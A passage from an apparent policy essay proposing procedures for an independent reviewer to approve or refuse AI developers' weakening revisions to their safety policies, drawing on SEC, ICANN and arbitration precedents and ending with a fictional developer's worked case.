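1. **Before day 0.** The developer files a marked-up copy of every document it wants to change, a label for each clause, its reasons and its evidence. It publishes the marked-up copy and a public version of the reasons within two working days.
2. **Day 7.** The reviewer confirms that the filing is complete or lists what is missing. If something important is missing, the count starts again when it arrives.
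3. **Day 21.** Outside comments close, and people have another week to reply to one another.
4. **Day 35.** The reviewer, which can ask questions at any stage, sends the developer its provisional grounds for any refusal.
5. **Day 45.** The reviewer publishes its decision. It can extend the deadline once, by 30 days, if it explains why.

The comment period is modeled on ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022). Before its board adopts a policy that substantially affects outsiders, ICANN must give at least 21 days' notice and let people see and answer each other's comments. Afterwards it publishes the board's rationale, each director's vote and any statement a director wants to add. A safety reviewer should publish its members' votes and dissents too.

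Most commenters would not see the confidential evidence, so they could say little about whether a safeguard works. They could still find anything the new policy drops that the developer's summary omits, as an outside reader did with Anthropic's 2024 rewrite. The reviewer should answer the substantial points regardless of how many people made them, because a developer's customers or critics could easily organise thousands of identical letters.

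Forty-five days is a long wait for a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic does, but it applies only to changes that weaken the policy. A developer could still publish improvements at any time, and it would have a reason to group the weakening changes into a few well-prepared filings.

### Silence and the policy in force

In the autumn of 2025 the SEC let 16 rule changes through without deciding on them, as it acknowledged in the Federal Register (2025). One was a proposal by the BOX exchange to list options on funds that hold commodities. According to a separate notice in the Federal Register, BOX filed the proposal on 25 April and the SEC published it on 15 May. The SEC opened formal proceedings on 17 June and set a deadline of 11 November, which it missed.

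The SEC's list gives no reason for the missed deadlines, but the SEC's *Pending Administrative Proceedings* (2025) records that the agency had no appropriations from 1 October to 12 November. Nine of the 16 deadlines fell in that period, and the other seven fell within three days after it. The changes may all have been harmless, but the SEC had opened formal proceedings on 11 of them, so it had not been ready to approve those on first review.

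A private reviewer could also run out of money or staff. If its silence counted as approval, a developer could get changes that weaken its policy through without review by filing ten at once, or by filing in the week before a holiday. If silence counted as refusal, the reviewer could block a good change by doing nothing, without giving reasons.

In the illustrative model used earlier, approving an unexamined proposal is slightly better than refusing it. With the model's starting values, refusal averts 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of harm on average and causes 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, a net loss of 0.8 compared with approval. Refusal becomes better if fewer than about 56 per cent of proposals are justified, and the model assumes 60 per cent. A rule that treats silence as approval would attract weaker proposals, and a small number of them would be enough to make refusal the better choice.

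A better rule would send the decision to an appeal panel if the reviewer misses its deadline. The panel would have 30 days to decide, and the old policy would stay in force in the meantime. If the panel also missed its deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision. The charter or contract should let a court appoint a substitute if both bodies have ceased to exist, so that the policy could still be changed.

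Keeping the old policy in force during the review makes delay a problem for the developer, which can reduce that problem by filing early. A developer that realises in January that it will miss a commitment due in June has time for a full review. If the new text applied during the review, the developer would benefit from filing late and answering questions slowly, and it could finish training a model before anyone decided whether the training was allowed.

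### Urgent changes

Under section 19(b), a rule change can take effect summarily if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, or safeguard securities or funds. Keeping up with a competitor is not one of the listed grounds. Once a change takes effect this way, the exchange must promptly file it through the ordinary process.

A safety reviewer should have a similarly narrow power. It could let a developer weaken its policy urgently if following the policy would make people less safe, or if a law or court order left the developer no choice. A developer seeking relief because of a rival's new model would have to use the ordinary procedure and provide evidence.

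One member of the reviewing panel would always be on call and would answer an urgent request within 24 hours. Any permission granted would last at most 30 days and cover no more than the emergency required. The full panel would confirm or cancel it within a week. The developer could not renew the permission on the same facts, because repeated renewals would amount to a permanent change without proper review.

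If the developer could not reach the member on call, and waiting would probably cause serious harm, it could act alone for up to 72 hours. It would have to immediately report what it had done. The panel would later judge the decision by what the developer's staff knew at the time, and would treat it as a breach if no reasonable person could have believed there was an emergency.

Nobody should grant temporary permission for a step the developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The developer can't recall published weights the way it can stop serving a model from its own computers.

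### Models trained or released under the disputed text

If the developer has followed the old policy while waiting, a refusal leaves it with nothing to undo. If it acted under a temporary permission, its past conduct remains valid, much as an exchange's conduct before a suspension does, but the developer must bring the model back within the old policy when the permission ends. It might have to complete a missing test or restore a safeguard by a fixed date, and suspend access if it misses that date.

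A developer that acted without permission would have been in breach from the first day and should normally suspend the model at once. If customers depended on the model and the danger was low, the reviewer might allow them two weeks to move to another, but the developer should not earn anything from the model in that time.

Training is harder to reverse than a release. Deleting the weights would be wasteful if the developer could still supply the missing protection, for instance by running an evaluation it had skipped. The developer could instead store the model under the security that the old policy required and stop using it until the model passes. Missing security is harder to remedy, because someone may already have copied the weights. The developer would need to investigate who had access, and might have to treat the model as stolen when planning its other safeguards.

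The rule should also cover successor models. Otherwise a developer could use an unapproved model to generate training data for the next one, then give up the original without losing much. The developer should hold back the next model until both have passed the missing checks. Extending the rule to all software the first model helped write would be impractical.

### Limits on the reviewer

The reviewer may refuse a revision but not rewrite it. If it could draft the policy, it would share responsibility for running the company, and it would later have to judge changes to its own wording. This limit is less strict in practice, because a reviewer that can refuse a text can also hint at what it would accept. Exchanges, for example, often amend their proposals while the SEC is considering them. BOX amended its options proposal 12 days after filing it.

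Such bargaining is useful as long as others can see it. The reviewer should put its objections on the record in writing, and the developer should draft and file any amendment. The reviewer could approve some clauses and refuse others if the approved ones made sense alone, but it could not write clauses itself. For example, if a reviewer of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had been willing to accept a temporary exemption from the hardest security requirement, it could only have said so and waited for Anthropic to propose one.

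The reviewer must give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. In *Susquehanna v. SEC* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington sent back the SEC's approval of a funding plan for the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options trades, because the SEC had relied on the corporation's own analysis without examining it properly. The court left the plan in force while the SEC reviewed it again, partly because the SEC could unwind it later. The SEC refused the plan in 2019. A safety reviewer should likewise explain why it believes a developer's evidence. If it refuses a change, it should say what further evidence might alter the result.

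The reviewer's power covers only changes that weaken the policy. It could not, for example, block the release of a model that complied with the policy or demand an unrelated promise in exchange for its consent. Because the reviewer decides which clauses count as weakenings, the obvious risk is that it would stretch the definition. An appeal body should therefore decide afresh whether a clause is a weakening.

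Under the removal rules proposed earlier, an appeal could challenge the members' decision but not their membership. A design paper for ICANN's appeal panel similarly proposed fixed five-year terms and removal only for specified causes such as corruption.

### Overriding a refusal

A developer might accept a veto more readily if a large majority of its board could override a refusal and the board published its reasons. ICANN's board has a somewhat similar power. It can reject advice that governments agree on, but only with 60 per cent of the vote, and it must explain why and look for a compromise.

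A high voting threshold for overriding the reviewer achieves little if the directors who approved the revision also vote on the override, because a board that approved it unanimously could override the reviewer unanimously too. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust directly elects three of the seven directors. If the other four all favoured a revision, a five-vote threshold would require the support of one of the trust's directors, and a six-vote threshold would require two. Any one of the three could block the override only if the vote had to be unanimous.

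In the illustrative model, if the board overrides refusals regardless of whether they are right, the veto stops being worth the delay once the board overrides about 73 per cent of them. A real board might do more damage with fewer overrides, since it would care most about the weakenings worth the most money.

Publishing its reasons for overriding the reviewer would restrain a board somewhat. A listed company risks a lawsuit if those reasons mislead investors, and its staff could compare them with the reviewer's. But publicity alone may not stop a board that has made up its mind. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 at length, and the new text stayed in force despite strong criticism.

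The veto has no force if the people who wanted the revision can override a refusal on their own, immediately and permanently. It would keep some force if an override also needed the consent of a body that had not proposed the revision, took effect only after 60 days, and expired after six months. But an override with those limits would give the developer little that an appeal would not, so a good appeal procedure with no override is the simpler choice.

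### A second panel

An appeal panel could consist of three qualified people who had no part in the original decision. The developer would have 14 days to appeal and the panel 30 days to decide. The panel would consider the same evidence as the reviewer, plus any the developer could not reasonably have provided earlier.

The panel should decide afresh whether a clause is a weakening and whether the reviewer followed its procedure. On whether the evidence justified the change, it should defer to the reviewer and ask only whether a reasonable reviewer could have reached the same conclusion. Otherwise the developer would get a second chance at approval. In the illustrative model, the reviewer wrongly passes 30 per cent of unjustified weakenings. If a second panel with the same error rates independently reconsidered every refusal, 51 per cent of unjustified weakenings would pass. The panel would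 also approve many justified changes that the reviewer had wrongly refused, but the veto's net value would fall from 1.34 to about 1.27 per proposal, before counting the extra delay.

People other than the developer may want to challenge an approval. Suppose a panel examined every approval, reversed half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reversed a tenth of the right ones. In the model, the gain would be 0.6 − 0.384, or about 0.22 per proposal, which the harm from delay could easily exceed. It would be better to allow such appeals only if one of the reviewer's members dissented, or if the trust or a substantial group of employees identified a specific error. The approved text should not take effect during a short appeal, because the developer might otherwise do something irreversible.

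Reviewing an approval can delay a proposal for months without changing the result. SEC staff approved a proposal for a cryptocurrency fund on 22 July 2025, but a stay kept the approval from taking effect while the commissioners reviewed it. The commissioners replaced it with their own approval in an order published on 21 November, four months later.

Some decisions should be open to correction long after the appeal deadline. ICANN lets people affected by a decision ask for reconsideration if its board or staff overlooked material information or relied on false information. If a developer used false test results to get a policy change approved, the reviewer should be able to withdraw the approval at any time and treat the old policy as having stayed in force.

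### ICANN's Independent Review Process

ICANN's process for serious disputes shows how slow an appeal can become. Three arbitrators decide afresh whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws, but they do not overrule the board's reasonable business judgements. The bylaws set a target of six months for a decision.

The best-known case concerned the right to run the internet domain .web. Nu Dot Co won it at auction with a bid of $135 million, using money from Verisign, which runs .com. The runner-up, Afilias, complained in 2018 that the two companies' arrangement broke the auction rules. The arbitrators ruled on 20 May 2021 (ICANN, *Web Independent Review Process Update*, 2021). Verisign, which had an interest in the result, said this was two and a half years after Afilias began the case.

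The arbitrators found that ICANN had breached its articles and bylaws because its staff moved towards a contract with Nu Dot Co before the board had considered whether the bid was proper. They declined to cancel the bid or award .web to Afilias, and sent that question back to ICANN. According to Domain Incite's *web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem*, ICANN had to pay $1,198,493 for the proceedings and $450,000 towards Afilias's legal fees.

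Afilias then asked the arbitrators for more and lost. They called the application frivolous and ordered Afilias to pay ICANN $237,000, according to Domain Name Wire's *Panel admonishes Afilias over web appeal, Verisign claims victory* (2021). Domain Incite reported that ICANN took another 16 months to decide the question the arbitrators had returned to it. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, began a second case in July 2023 (for the history, see Murphy's *web fight back in “court”*, 2023). Altanovo was still filing arguments in February 2025, more than six years after the first complaint (Altanovo, 2025).

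The ICDR, which administers the cases, reports in *IRP Standing Panel* that ICANN now has a standing group of arbitrators. That should save the time parties once spent finding suitable arbitrators. A safety reviewer would also need a rule for questions sent back to it, such as a 14-day deadline. One case like .web would use about 11 per cent of the $15 million legal reserve suggested earlier, excluding the reviewer's own lawyers.

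### Arbitration

If the veto rests on a contract, the parties can agree to send disputes to an arbitrator. The reviewer cannot be the arbitrator because it is a party to the contract. Arbitration is private, which suits disputes about security, and the parties can choose an arbitrator who understands AI.

American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may set one aside for corruption, fraud, evident partiality, or misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. The Act does not list an ordinary error of law among these grounds. A court may also correct plain miscalculations and similar mistakes.

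The parties in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), which FindLaw reproduces, tried to expand a court's power to review an arbitration award. Hall Street, an Oregon landlord, wanted the toymaker Mattel to pay for cleaning up polluted well water on land Mattel had leased. During the lawsuit they agreed to arbitrate, and instructed the judge to reject any award that contained a legal error or lacked substantial evidence. The arbitrator decided for Mattel. The judge found a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then decided for Hall Street.

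The Supreme Court held that the Act's grounds are exclusive, so the parties could not widen them by contract. It reasoned that full appeals would make arbitration just the first step in a longer lawsuit. Three justices dissented, two of them because they thought courts should respect what the parties had fairly agreed. The majority left open whether other law might permit wider review. Later that year, in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV*, the California Supreme Court allowed wider review under California's arbitration statute.

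*Hall Street* restricts only what a court may do with an award, so the contract can still require the arbitrator to decide afresh whether a clause is a weakening and to defer to the reviewer on everything else. If the arbitrator ignored that instruction, a court might well not intervene. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld an award because the arbitrator had at least arguably interpreted the contract, whether or not his interpretation was correct.

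The contract can reduce this risk by providing for an appeal to other arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association offers one for serious legal errors and clearly wrong findings of fact. The contract could also sensibly let the arbitrators cancel a refusal but not approve the revision. The reviewer would then have to decide again by a fixed date, which guards against a single mistaken award permanently removing a protection.

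### Courts, agencies and notified bodies

Courts are well suited to deciding what a charter or contract means, and should do so without deferring to the reviewer. They are less suited to deciding whether 10 days of testing are as good as 30. On such questions, a court should ask only whether the reviewer acted honestly, considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation.

Even that limited review can matter. In June 2022 the SEC refused to let an exchange list Grayscale's bitcoin fund, although it had approved similar funds based on bitcoin futures. In August 2023 the appeals court in Washington overturned the refusal because the SEC had not adequately explained the difference. The SEC approved the fund in January 2024. A safety reviewer that refused one developer a change it had allowed another should likewise expect to have to explain the difference. But the process took about a year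 and a half from refusal to approval, which is longer than most AI models stay at the frontier.

A public agency can examine everything again, as a veto imposed by an American statute probably requires. It should have a deadline too.

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act also requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies, which are private certifiers, including decisions on certificates they have issued. The article does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take, how much the appeal body should defer to the notified body, or whether the original decision applies in the meantime. An appeal handled within the notified body has limited independence, even if different staff decide it. Because the article covers certificates already issued, outsiders might be able to challenge an approval, but the article does not say who may appeal.

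| Route | What it should decide afresh | Where it should defer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel | Whether a clause is a weakening; whether the reviewer followed its procedure | Whether the evidence justified the change | Few people are both expert and independent |
| Arbitration | The same, if the contract says so | The same, if the contract says so | Courts correct few of an arbitrator's mistakes |
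| Court | What the charter, contract or statute means | Nearly all technical judgements | Slow, expensive and hard to keep confidential |
| Public agency | The whole decision | Nowhere, though it should answer the reviewer's reasons | Political pressure or too few staff |
| Notified body's appeal procedure | Left open by Article 44 | Left open by Article 44 | May not be independent |

Appeals under a voluntary veto could go first to a second panel, with courts hearing only questions about the contract and claims of serious misconduct. Appeals under a statutory veto could go straight to the agency. Offering all of these routes in sequence would let the side with more money wear down the other.

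### A revision from filing to appeal

Larkfield, a fictional developer, promises that an outside team will spend 30 days attacking the safeguards of every new or altered model before release. In March 2027 it files three edits. One corrects the name of a test, one adds a monthly count of safety incidents, and one cuts the outside attack from 30 days to 10. Larkfield argues that better tools have made the work faster. Outside testers found 50 serious flaws in its last four models, 46 of them within 10 days.

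| Date in 2027 | What happens | Outside attack required before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkfield files the revision | 30 days |
| 3 March | It publishes the marked-up text; the correction and the incident count take effect | 30 days |
| 18 March | It finds a dangerous flaw in a released model, Lark 3, and requests an urgent change | 30 days |
| 19 March | The member on call grants permission until 18 April | 5 days for the repaired Lark 3; 30 for other models |
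| 24 March | Comments close; Larkfield releases the repaired model | As above |
| 26 March | The full panel confirms the permission | As above |
| 7 April | The reviewer sends its provisional grounds for refusal | As above |
| 16 April | The reviewer refuses the ten-day rule | As above |
| 18 April | The temporary permission ends | 30 days |
| 26 April | Larkfield appeals | 30 days |
| 26 May | The appeal panel returns one question to the reviewer | 30 days |
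| 9 June | The reviewer approves a narrower rule | 10 days for repairs; 30 for new models |

Larkfield could have responded to the emergency by withdrawing Lark 3, but some customers used it to detect attacks on their computer networks, and no other model could replace it in time. The member on call therefore allowed a repaired version for existing customers only, after five days of outside testing. The testers kept working for the rest of the 30 days and found nothing serious, so Larkfield could keep the repaired model in service when the permission ended.

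The reviewer refused the ten-day rule because two of the four late flaws had let users obtain help with biological weapons. Larkfield argued on appeal that a faster test did not weaken the policy. The appeal panel considered this question afresh and disagreed, because the old text guaranteed 30 days. Larkfield also pointed to a trial in which newer tools had found three of the four late flaws within ten days. The reviewer had not mentioned the trial in its reasons, so the panel gave the reviewer 14 days to consider the evidence.

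The trial did not justify the original proposal, because the one flaw the tools missed was one of the two most dangerous. But it showed that the tools worked well on models that differed only slightly from ones already tested. Larkfield therefore amended its proposal to cover only repairs, and the reviewer approved it. The amended version gave up less protection than the original, so it needed no new comment period.

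The procedure lasted 100 days but delayed Larkfield's next release by only 20. The outside team began attacking a new model, Lark 4, on 20 April. Larkfield had hoped to release it on 30 April but had to wait until 20 May. If it had released the model on 30 April, it would have been in breach and would have had to suspend access until the test was complete.
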